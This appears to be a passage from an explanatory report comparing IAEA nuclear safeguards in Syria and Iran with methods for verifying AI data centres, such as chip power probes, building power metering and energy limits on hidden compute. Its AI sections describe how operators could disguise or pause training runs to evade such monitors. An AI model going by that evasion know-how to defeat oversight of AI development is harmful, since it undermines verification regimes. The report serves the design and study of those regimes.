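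| Operating and purchase records | When work began, and what the equipment was for | Documents that inspectors can check against other evidence |
| Interviews | Who did the work, and why | People who are free to answer |

Material accounting is a sum over a fixed period:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is an example. According to the IAEA's report of September 2025, the stock grew from 408.6 to 440.9 kilograms in the four weeks before the attacks of June 2025. If Iran had removed nothing, inspectors who weighed it on 13 June should have found about 440.9 kilograms. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, which is about 42 kilograms of 60% material. Even if the weighing and the enrichment measurement had a combined error of 1%, or about 4 kilograms, inspectors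 would notice that 42 kilograms were missing.

Seals and cameras used between counts save inspectors from measuring everything again. If these tools fail for long enough, the IAEA may never recover the lost information. Iran stopped allowing many checks in February 2021 and had the agency's extra monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. As a result, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, and it does not expect to reconstruct the figures. Swipe samples taken at a centrifuge workshop today could show that it had handled uranium, but not how many centrifuges had left it in 2023.

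### One day at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. In April 2008 governments gave the IAEA information that the building had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet running and contained no nuclear fuel. By then Syria had removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left and buried it.

When inspectors visited on 23 June 2008, Syria opened every remaining building on the site and allowed sampling, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). Syria did not let them into three other places that governments had linked to the reactor. Satellite images showed landscaping at those places and the removal of large containers soon after the IAEA asked to see them.

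The swipes contained a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium. Syria replied that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also objected that one sample had three particles while four others taken within 30 metres had none.

This second objection gives the missile theory little support. If three particles had settled at random over five equally good samples, the chance of all three landing on the same one would be 1 in 25. Such clustering looks more like dust from a boot or a piece of equipment than fallout from an explosion. But Syria chose the example, so it is weak evidence about the site as a whole. The IAEA (2009) rejected the missile theory on other grounds, because the isotopes, chemistry and shape of the particles did not fit uranium munitions. Israel said only that it could not have been the source of the particles. The IAEA wanted to sample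 the debris and any salvaged equipment, which would have been the best test, but Syria never allowed this.

The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, relying mostly on evidence other than the swipes (IAEA 2011). The building's dimensions resembled those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and images taken just after the bombing showed what looked like a radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. During the 2008 visit, inspectors had seen enough pumping capacity to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water plant, but it had connected them to that plant only after the bombing.

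The uranium linked the site to nuclear work but did not show what kind. Other particles on the swipes were also ambiguous. Inspectors found graphite, which this type of reactor needs in large amounts, but the specks were too small for a laboratory to test whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor. They also found types of stainless steel that reactor builders and many other industries use.

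Records added some evidence about purpose that environmental samples could not have provided. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said it was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration, and the commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA could not rule out that the barite was for shielding nuclear facilities.

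In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance. The IAEA still had no assessment of the three other places, and it did not know where the uranium on the swipes had come from.

### The particles in Damascus

In those years the IAEA did resolve another Syrian case about unexpected uranium. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found processed uranium of an undeclared type at a small research reactor in Damascus. Syria first suggested that it came from laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the IAEA's samples did not support either explanation.

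Syria then said that staff had prepared tens of grams of uranyl nitrate, a uranium compound, from ore concentrate made at a plant in Homs. The IAEA noticed scientific papers describing different experiments from the ones Syria had declared, and asked to see the plant. On 1 April 2011 inspectors took swipes there and sampled specific batches of the concentrate. Syria's atomic energy commission provided some documents and arranged for the researchers to discuss their experiments in person. The results were "not inconsistent" with Syria's account, and the IAEA went back to routine inspections at the reactor.

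The same agency, dealing with the same government, could explain particles in Damascus but not at Dair Alzour. Access to the suspected source accounts for much of the difference. Syria also had far less to lose by explaining tens of grams in a declared laboratory than by admitting to a secret reactor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

### Syria opens up

Access began to widen while Bashar al-Assad was still president. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, met Assad in March 2024, and in late June Syria let inspectors take samples at two of the three related places, according to the IAEA (2024). By the end of the year the agency had samples from all three. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples from one place contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium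 oxide.

This suggests that old traces can remain detectable, because 16 years had passed since the IAEA's first request and Syria had landscaped the sites in the meantime. But the particles, like those from 2008, supported only limited conclusions. Uranium oxide is an early-stage material for several products, including metal reactor fuel, and the swipes could not show how much uranium Syria had processed or where it had gone.

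Syria's new government, which replaced Assad's in late 2024, wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a site that Syria had never declared and invited inspectors to examine it, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Grossi told reporters that when inspectors went in August, they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

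About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal were inside. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Zappei (2026) in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor': IAEA*.

The amount suggests that the fuel was meant to run the reactor, because an experiment would need much less. In 2011 the IAEA estimated that the reactor core had 843 fuel channels, so 55 tonnes would put about 65 kilograms in each. A full load for the Yongbyon reactor is about 50 tonnes, so Syria had apparently made all or nearly all of a first load.

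Measuring the material also corrected outsiders' account of it. Israeli officials told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that they had spent two years watching "Site 99", a store of nuclear material from the reactor project. A US official said that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. If this was the site that Syria declared, that description left out the most important part, the finished fuel.

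The IAEA's confidential report of 1 September 2026 identified a fuel fabrication plant and a storage site in Syria as facilities that Assad's government should have declared, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). Of the three places linked to Dair Alzour, one was for converting uranium or making fuel. The other two had stored construction materials, and one of them was also meant for reprocessing spent fuel. Excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

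The discovery of a fuel plant also suggests how uranium could have reached a reactor that had no fuel in it, since workers or equipment could have carried dust there from the plant. Inspectors now have the fuel, so they can compare its isotopes and impurities with those of the particles from 2008. That is a much better test of where the particles came from than arguing over whether missiles left them.

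Syria gave the IAEA design information for the facilities and accounts of the uranium, and inspectors installed cameras at the store. On 9 September the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). At the time, results were still pending for swipe samples from two more places, where inspectors had seen no nuclear material on 19 August.

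Inspectors found the 73 tonnes in one store, and the IAEA would need to trace the uranium back through the fuel plant to its source to know whether Assad's government ever had more. Syria has no Additional Protocol in force, so wider access still depends heavily on the government's goodwill. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, urged Syria to adopt one without delay.

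Even full access was limited in what it could show about intentions. Grossi said the reactor's configuration was very efficient for producing weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

More visits alone would probably not have settled the case. In 2024 inspectors entered places they had waited 16 years to see, and found particles there. They reached the fuel only after a new government, which had no reason to keep the old government's secret, told them where it was.

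### Iran after June 2025

The IAEA inspected Iran much more than Syria until Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. The United States joined the attacks, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

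Access partly recovered that autumn. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to Grossi's statement of 19 November 2025. They did not get into the bombed enrichment plants.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September Grossi said that inspectors had gone six months with virtually no access to Iran's facilities, Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported. On 19 November he told the Board that inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter, according to Murphy.

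Iran called it "irrational" and "materially impracticable" to expect normal inspections in a country under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The argument has some force, because the IAEA itself pulled its staff out in 2025, but it doesn't fully explain why access remained closed. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi's repeated assurance that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the damaged plants.

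Danger to inspectors also doesn't justify withholding a written account of the uranium, because Iran could send one without admitting anyone. Iran may fear that its enemies would use the account to choose targets. The agency's rules make no exception for that fear, but it is probably a more serious obstacle than the rubble.

### The missing 60% uranium

The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA estimated the 440.9-kilogram total from Iran's information, its own checks up to 12 June 2025 and the plants' past output. Since that date, the agency has not been able to say how much of the uranium remains or where it is.

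All of this material was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which would weigh about 650 kilograms, not counting the cylinders, and could be carried by truck. On the day the attacks began, Araghchi wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Iran may have moved some of the stock before the bombing or dug some out since, and some may still be under the rubble.

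Swipes from Fordow could not show whether the stock had been removed, had burned or was still there. Iran openly enriched uranium to 60% at the site, so inspectors should expect 60% particles on almost any surface in all three cases.

The number of particles would not help much either. If the bombing released 40 grams of the uranium, less than a ten-thousandth of the stock, and it settled evenly over a hectare as particles a micrometre across, each square metre would carry about 800 million of them. A release a hundred times larger would leave even more particles on the cloths, but it would still be only 4 kilograms out of 441. A large survey of soil and debris, using bulk analysis, might give a rough estimate of how much escaped. But if that estimate were 100 kilograms and wrong by a factor of two, the error alone would be enough uranium for one or more weapons.

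To account for the stock, inspectors have to find the cylinders, check any seals, weigh the contents and measure their enrichment. They would then compare the total with the June 2025 estimate and ask Iran to explain any difference. Damage makes this harder even if Iran cooperates. Suppose inspectors recovered cylinders holding 380 kilograms. The other 61 kilograms would contain about 37 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon, and could be in the rubble, in damaged pipes or in a store elsewhere. Inspectors would have to rely largely on trust to accept that the rest was destroyed, unless measurements of the debris could narrow the gap.

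### What swipes could still show in Iran

Swipes could test some of what Iran might say about the stock. If Iran said that bombs had burst the cylinders in a particular tunnel, the tunnel's walls should hold many particles of uranium enriched to 60%, many of them still containing fluorine from the gas. Clean swipes from those walls would be strong evidence against the claim. Heavy contamination would show that some gas escaped there, but not that all of it did.

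Environmental samples could also reveal enrichment beyond 60%. Inspectors would have to allow for the 83.7% particles found at Fordow in 2023, so one or two similar particles would be weak evidence of this. Many particles near 90%, especially on equipment that had produced only low enriched uranium before the attacks, would be hard to explain as an old fluctuation in enrichment levels.

Dating could help to show whether Iran had enriched uranium since the attacks, because enrichment leaves thorium behind and new thorium then builds up as the uranium decays. Uranium enriched to 60% in centrifuges contains roughly 0.6% uranium-234, so a particle one micrometre across would give about six thorium counts for each year of age. In December 2026, a particle from June 2025 would give about nine counts and one from December 2025 about six. The random error on each count is about three, so a laboratory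 could not tell the two particles apart. With a hundred particles from each batch, the totals would differ clearly, at about 900 and 600, provided the laboratory had not mixed up particles from several batches.

Swipes would be more informative at a place where Iran has never declared any enriched uranium. Particles of uranium enriched to 60% in a warehouse or a military tunnel would suggest that the stock, or equipment that had touched it, had passed through. Inspectors would first have to rule out dust carried from Fordow on vehicles or clothing, and they would still not know how long the cylinders had stayed.

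A declared site at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan) deserves a visit too. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant there. Inspectors planned to examine the plant the next day but cancelled when the attacks began. Clean swipes from its pipework and floors would be fairly good evidence that it had never run, as long as Iran had not replaced the equipment before inspectors arrived.

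## Measuring a running AI data center during a visit

Enrichment leaves dust that inspectors can find later, but computing leaves little except logs and slight wear. Inspectors at a data center therefore learn most by measuring the chips while they run. The obvious thing to measure is the current a chip draws, which changes with what the chip is doing and can be recorded from outside with the inspectors' own instrument.

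### What an inspector would want to know

Companies use AI chips mainly for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Many proposals to limit AI development single out large training runs. If a site's operator has declared only inference, an inspector would therefore want to know whether any chips are training a model and how much total computing the site is doing.

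*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studied rules for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Although a visit of a few hours covers a tiny part of such a project, inspectors who arrive unannounced have a fair chance of finding it running, because a project that long is in progress on most days.

Some proposals go well beyond visits. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would accept continuous on-site checks of how they use their chips, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If those checks did not give enough assurance, the host would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would keep confirming that they stayed off. Confirming that chips are off is fairly easy, while telling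 what they are doing when on is much harder. To confirm that they are off, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest measuring the building's power draw, as long as inspectors also know about any backup generators.

### Why training has a rhythm

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. In the optimizer update, the chip makes those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. The optimizer update is the easiest part to recognize in a chip's current, because the chip spends most of that time moving numbers in and out of memory and draws less power than during the other two parts.

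A large training run also makes a whole building's power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle that a meter can record. Many chips process separate examples at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. Power drops by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. All the chips follow the same cycle, so their swings add up. Inference servers also work in steps, but requests join and leave at every step, so their power varies irregularly.

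AI chips already measure their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reports it. The operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Inspectors can avoid this by bringing their own probe, just as they bring their own cloths for swipe samples.

### Five seconds on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, to measure the magnetic field that the current produces. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 activities unrelated to AI, including sitting idle.

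They then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, first to separate AI work from other work and then to separate training from inference. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but the classifier was still right about 95% of the time when it used only one reading in 256. Inspectors might therefore manage with slower equipment.

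A five-second recording would fit into even the shortest visit, but an error rate of 3% is high for a large site. If 10,000 chips were all running permitted inference and the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of them, inspectors would have 300 false alarms. Repeating the recordings would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier always mistook a particular kind of inference for training.

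Later experiments suggest that it might. Language models do inference in two stages, reading the request (prefill) and generating the answer (decode). Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of inference covered only prefill. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two versions of their classifier to new recordings, also from an H200. One version labelled every prefill recording as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of them but completely missed a run in which training was hidden beside inference. This was a harsh test because the two teams used different sampling rates and a different set of models, but inspectors would face similar differences whenever they took a classifier from a laboratory to somebody else's data center.

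Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which added 680 recordings. For each disguise, they gave the classifier examples of the other three and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. An additional check aimed at the optimizer update raised the last figure to at least 98%. They devised this check after finding the weakness, so it may work less well against new disguises. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% on the four models for which they measured the slowdown.

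### Comparing a chip with its own permitted work

If inspectors know what the permitted work looks like, they do not need to know what every kind of hidden training looks like. Scher and Thiergart proposed that the host run its usual permitted work while an inspector, with temporary access to the code, confirms what is running and measures the chips. These measurements serve as a reference. Later, the inspector only compares new measurements with the reference, and asks to review the code again if they differ too much. Scher and Thiergart were unsure how stable the reference measurements would be over time, and whether inspectors could be confident they had been shown the real code.

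Kimpson tested the idea with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a model of 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson fitted a program to this work alone, without any examples of training, to score how unusual each five-second stretch is. He then set a threshold that 5% of the stretches in separate recordings of declared work exceeded. The program raises an alarm when three of five consecutive, overlapping stretches exceed the threshold.

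On the test day, the chip ran inference with hidden bursts of training that lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The program detected all 188 bursts that the recordings covered in full, though in 47 cases the alarm was already on when the burst began. For bursts that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. In separate tests, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

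But the margin was narrow. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The disguises were also not adapted to this program, and an operator who knew how the scoring worked might do better.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds reassuring, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. If a monitor raises no alarms in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about:

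3 / T alarms per hour

The program raised no alarms in 0.475 hours of inference, so its false-alarm rate could be anything up to about six an hour, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many if inspectors monitored each chip separately, because a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

#### One session is not enough

A single visit may be too short to make a good reference recording. In a smaller test, Kimpson built references from ten five-second stretches spread over about four minutes of a single inference run. On average, such a reference wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days. It also flagged 11% of the rest of its own run, so the errors came partly from how little the reference contained and partly from differences between runs and days. The full reference, which Kimpson recorded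 over several days, flagged only 0.6% of inference on the test day.

Inspectors using this method would therefore do better with several short sessions on different days than one long one. They would also have to record everything the operator is allowed to run. Kimpson's declared work came from one small model, but a commercial site may run many models, with demand that changes by the hour.

Inspectors would notice some gaps in the reference but not others. When Kimpson left idling and prefill out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time on the test day. Inspectors would soon notice and correct that. But when Kimpson used idling to set the threshold without also fitting the program to it, the threshold rose so far that the program missed all 188 bursts of training and raised no false alarms. The same can happen if an operator trains a model while inspectors are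 making the reference, and the inspectors would then wrongly conclude from the lack of alarms that nothing was wrong.

Inspectors can guard against a faulty detection program by asking the operator to run some known training and checking that the program flags it. The IAEA similarly tests its laboratories by sending them cloths with known traces of uranium. In Kimpson's test, the faulty program flagged only 0.17% of known training, so one such check would have exposed it. But a program that detects ordinary training can still miss disguised training, so the test should resemble the training inspectors are most worried about missing.

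#### What an alarm means

An alarm from this method shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip spent on calculations unrelated to AI. The method also flagged runs that carried out the steps of training but discarded every change to the model. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because calculations unrelated to AI score about the same as training.

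Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declared work. The IAEA treated the 83.7% particles at Fordow in much the same way. At a data center, inspectors might ask to review the code or have the declared work run again on a computer they trust. If the host allows only the measurement, the alarm remains unexplained.

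### Metering a whole building

Clamping a probe to every chip would take a long time and expose a lot of equipment to inspectors. They could instead measure the power entering a building or a row of computers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this with simulated data, because real measurements from large sites are confidential. In the simulation, one large job took 90% of the power allotted to AI work, and eight small training jobs took the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as either training or inference.

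Looking for a peak at one frequency is a simple way to find a rhythm, but it works poorly because the rhythm of real training drifts, for example when an overheated chip slows all the others. In the simulations, such a test caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice, it measures how far the signal at each frequency stands above the typical level. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

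V = (sum of the signal's height along the path − total change in frequency) / 36

Height is the natural logarithm of the ratio to the typical level, and the change is counted in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second. The second term penalizes paths that jump around, so random noise scores low even if each slice has a strong peak somewhere. The detector reports training when V exceeds about 0.91, a threshold at which it wrongly flags 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. A perfectly steady beat would need to average about 2.5 times the typical level to exceed this threshold.

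The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, even with the strongest drift they tried. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a period of τ seconds multiplies the height of a wave with f cycles a second by:

sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)

Averaging readings over half a second leaves 64% of a once-a-second wave, while averaging over a full second removes it, because each reading covers exactly one high and one low phase. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut detection to 32%. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would be useless for detecting the beat.

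The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements of power use, but the inference half is the researchers' own model, which they have not checked against a real site. This matters because some permitted work may also use power in a regular cycle. Servers that only do prefill under constant load, overnight jobs that process large batches of documents, and a chip's own power controls might all produce a cycle like that of training. A strong periodic signal therefore shows that something at the site runs on a regular cycle, but inspectors would still have to find out what.

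The method also can't detect training whose chips don't work in step, or whose beat falls outside the range it searches. Some sites may install batteries or other equipment to smooth their power use for the grid's benefit, which could hide the beat even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Inspectors would then need a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

### How long to watch

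In the simulations, five minutes is enough to detect most undisguised training, but not training that an operator has worked to hide. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight types of disguise, most of which barely affected the detector. Only one type worked well, and its most effective variant let training escape detection in 73% of five-minute periods.

A slightly longer visit would not solve this, because a single detection proves little. If each period gave an independent 27% chance of detection, inspectors would have a 98% chance of at least one detection in an hour. But 1% of periods at an innocent site also trigger the detector, so over a day of 288 periods, an innocent site would have a 94% chance of at least one false detection.

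The periods are not independent either, because a training run tends to keep the same basic rhythm and some rhythms are easier to hide than others. With the most effective disguise, the detector flagged only 1 to 7% of periods for runs with a rhythm between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore added up the evidence from successive periods. For each period they calculated p, the share of innocent periods that score at least as high. They then multiplied together one factor per period:

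factor = 1 / (2 × √p)

A period that scores higher than 99% of innocent ones has a p of 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5. A typical innocent period has a p of 0.5 and multiplies it by about 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, so five periods in a row at p = 0.01 would be enough. A very strong beat could push the total past 1,000 in ten minutes. In theory, this rule gives a false alarm at no more than one innocent site in 1,000, however long inspectors watch. In the simulations, it gave a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 days without a large training run.

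| Time observed | Runs caught, most effective disguise | Runs caught, next most effective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, one period alone | 27% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 100% |

The first row uses the simple test, with its 1% false-alarm rate, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The table still suggests that extending a visit from one hour to six would be very worthwhile, but staying beyond a day might add little. Of the 200 simulated runs with the most effective disguise, 25 produced no evidence on average, so this test would probably never catch them.

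Disguising a training run requires more computing, though. In a small experiment on a real chip, a model of 30 million parameters needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality with the most effective disguise. Nobody has tested whether this holds for large models, but if it does, a 60-day run would take about 116 days on the same chips, giving inspectors nearly twice as long to find it.

All these figures assume that training continues while inspectors are watching. An operator can save the run's progress, pause before they arrive and resume after they leave. Even the two hours' notice that the IAEA gives for some visits would be ample. Suppose training runs on 60 days out of 90, and inspectors come for one full day chosen at random. If they give no notice, they have about a 58% chance (two-thirds of 87%) of catching a run with the most effective disguise. That chance falls to zero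 if the operator gets notice and pauses the run.

Surprise matters much more for measurements during a short visit to a data center than for swipe sampling at an enrichment plant, where particles usually outlast the work that produced them. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring either at random times or so often that an operator could not practically slow down for each measurement. The simplest way to measure that often is to leave a sealed meter running between visits, as the IAEA does with cameras.

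### How much computing could be hidden

Power also says something about the amount of computing, since every operation costs energy. But an operation does not have a fixed price. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the total energy that a chip uses is the sum of three parts:

E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E_0

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and E_0 is the energy the chip uses for everything else. Inspectors can measure E, and the operator tells them C_d. They do not know the other values, so the same measured E is consistent with many different amounts of hidden work.

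The researchers defined β as the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of the work the chip could do in the same time at full speed in its declared number format. β is limited because the energy for hidden work must pass as energy used by the declared work, and the hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

They measured the energy costs on Nvidia A100 chips. A declared operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. The cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, β is the smaller of these two amounts:

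energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the chip's background power. The 2 is there because hidden work could use a simpler number format, which the chip can process twice as fast. More declared work makes hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less time for it. The two limits meet when declared work uses 42% of capacity. β is then 1.16, so the energy reading alone could leave room for more hidden work than the chip's entire declared capacity.

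There may be no real schedule that combines all the assumptions favouring the cheater. When Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of real runs that used the same energy, the dishonest run hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and inspectors would learn little even if it were 0.41.

They can learn more if they have other information:

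| What inspectors also know or assume | Upper limit on hidden work (β) |
|---|---|
| Only the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| What the declared work really costs, from running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two tested pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed loaded and ready for work throughout, which narrows the range of its background power | 0.059 |

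Each row also includes the conditions in the rows above it. The second row is already difficult to achieve. To reproduce the host chip's energy use on trusted hardware, inspectors must know how fast the chip was running, and they have no practical way to measure that yet, so β stays at about 1. The third row depends on a judgement about what work a cheater would hide. The operations that used the least energy in the tests only multiplied zeros, which would not help anyone train a model, so it is reasonable to assume that useful hidden work uses more. But tests on two pieces of one model do not establish a minimum for all useful work.

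If β were the same for a site of 10,000 such chips, 1.16 would correspond to the full-time work of 11,600 chips and 0.059 to that of 590. Kimpson and colleagues do not scale the figures up this way, because an operator could change the result by spreading its declared work unevenly across chips. The comparison still shows how much depends on the additional conditions.

Watching for longer does not reduce β. The researchers assume a perfect meter, so there is no measurement noise to average away. The remaining uncertainty is about how much energy each operation uses, and it is the same after a month of readings as after an hour. A long visit therefore helps inspectors recognize training but not count operations from energy alone.

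Baker and colleagues discuss another way to look for missing work, by comparing the hours that chips are active with the hours the declared work should need. Suppose 1,000 A100s run for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares 9 × 10^21 operations. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that work needs about 20,000 chip-hours, which leaves about 4,000 unexplained. But if the operator's software reaches only a third of the top speed, the declared work accounts for the whole day. Use of a chip's capacity can range from below 1% to around 90%, so inspectors would need a good idea of how efficiently the operator can run its work before treating a gap as suspicious.

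All these methods also require proof that the declared work took place. If an operator reports inference it never ran, it can use that time and energy for something else. A power meter cannot detect this, so inspectors would have to rerun samples of the declared work or check it in some other way.

### Whose meter, and where

The experiments assume that the meter readings can be trusted. At a real site, inspectors would have to look for unmetered cables and generators, and protect their equipment against tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the power readings against the cooling system and the building's heat output. These checks would be difficult in a very short visit, though inspectors could do much of the work once and then rely on seals.

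A host also has reason to be wary, because researchers have used power and magnetic signals to work out the design of AI models, so a fast probe on a chip could expose commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues propose an arrangement based on IAEA practice, in which inspectors read the instruments only on site and under supervision, and the host may open a random sample of them to check for hidden functions. A slow meter on the building's power supply should reveal less about individual models than a fast probe on one chip, so a host might accept it more readily. However, the slow meter has the least evidence behind it of the options, because researchers have so far tested it only in simulations.

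The chip-level evidence also has gaps. The probe in the two H200 studies did not measure the current that reaches the chip through its slot in the computer. The energy measurements on the A100s came from the chips' own counters rather than an outside meter. No one has published a test of reference recordings on a group of chips training one model together.

The researchers in these studies also devised the disguises themselves, and a government with a strong reason to cheat would probably try harder. Amodo, the company that supplied the H200 hardware for both chip-level studies, calls in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* for an independent team of attackers that would control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes.

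## Looking for AI computing that has already stopped

Inspectors who arrive after an operator has paused a training run have to rely on the traces it left, and none is as useful as a uranium particle. Files and logs can show exactly what a chip computed, but the host controls them. Electricity records and chip wear are harder to alter, but they show little more than that some computing took place.

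### Files, logs and leftover data

The most informative traces of a training run are the model itself and its checkpoints, the intermediate copies that operators save in case of a crash. These last as long as someone keeps them. But a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, so the host can carry it away on an ordinary drive and erase the rest.

AI chips also count their own operations, memory accesses and power use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has no sealed log. Whoever controls the computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. A clean log from a suspected cheater is therefore very weak evidence, though an incriminating log would still be strong evidence, since a host has no obvious reason to forge one.

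Billing records are better evidence when the suspect rents its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies already record, including chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. Customers cannot delete these records. They might show that a customer used 4,000 connected chips for a month, which would look a lot like training. But each company has records only of its own customers, and there are no billing records when an organisation uses chips it owns.

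The closest thing to an accidental trace is the data that stays in a chip's memory after a program ends. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes how researchers recovered images from the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that most AI developers use. A piece of a forbidden model recovered this way would be excellent evidence. But the next program may overwrite it, and the host can erase it by shutting the machine down, because a chip's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

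### Electricity records

The host usually can't delete its electricity records, because the utility holds them. Parshall (2026) reports in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States take readings every 15 minutes or every hour. Each utility sets its own rules for how long it keeps the readings.

Utilities already search electricity-use records for hidden activity. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help find cannabis growers. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, or as much as 20 American households.

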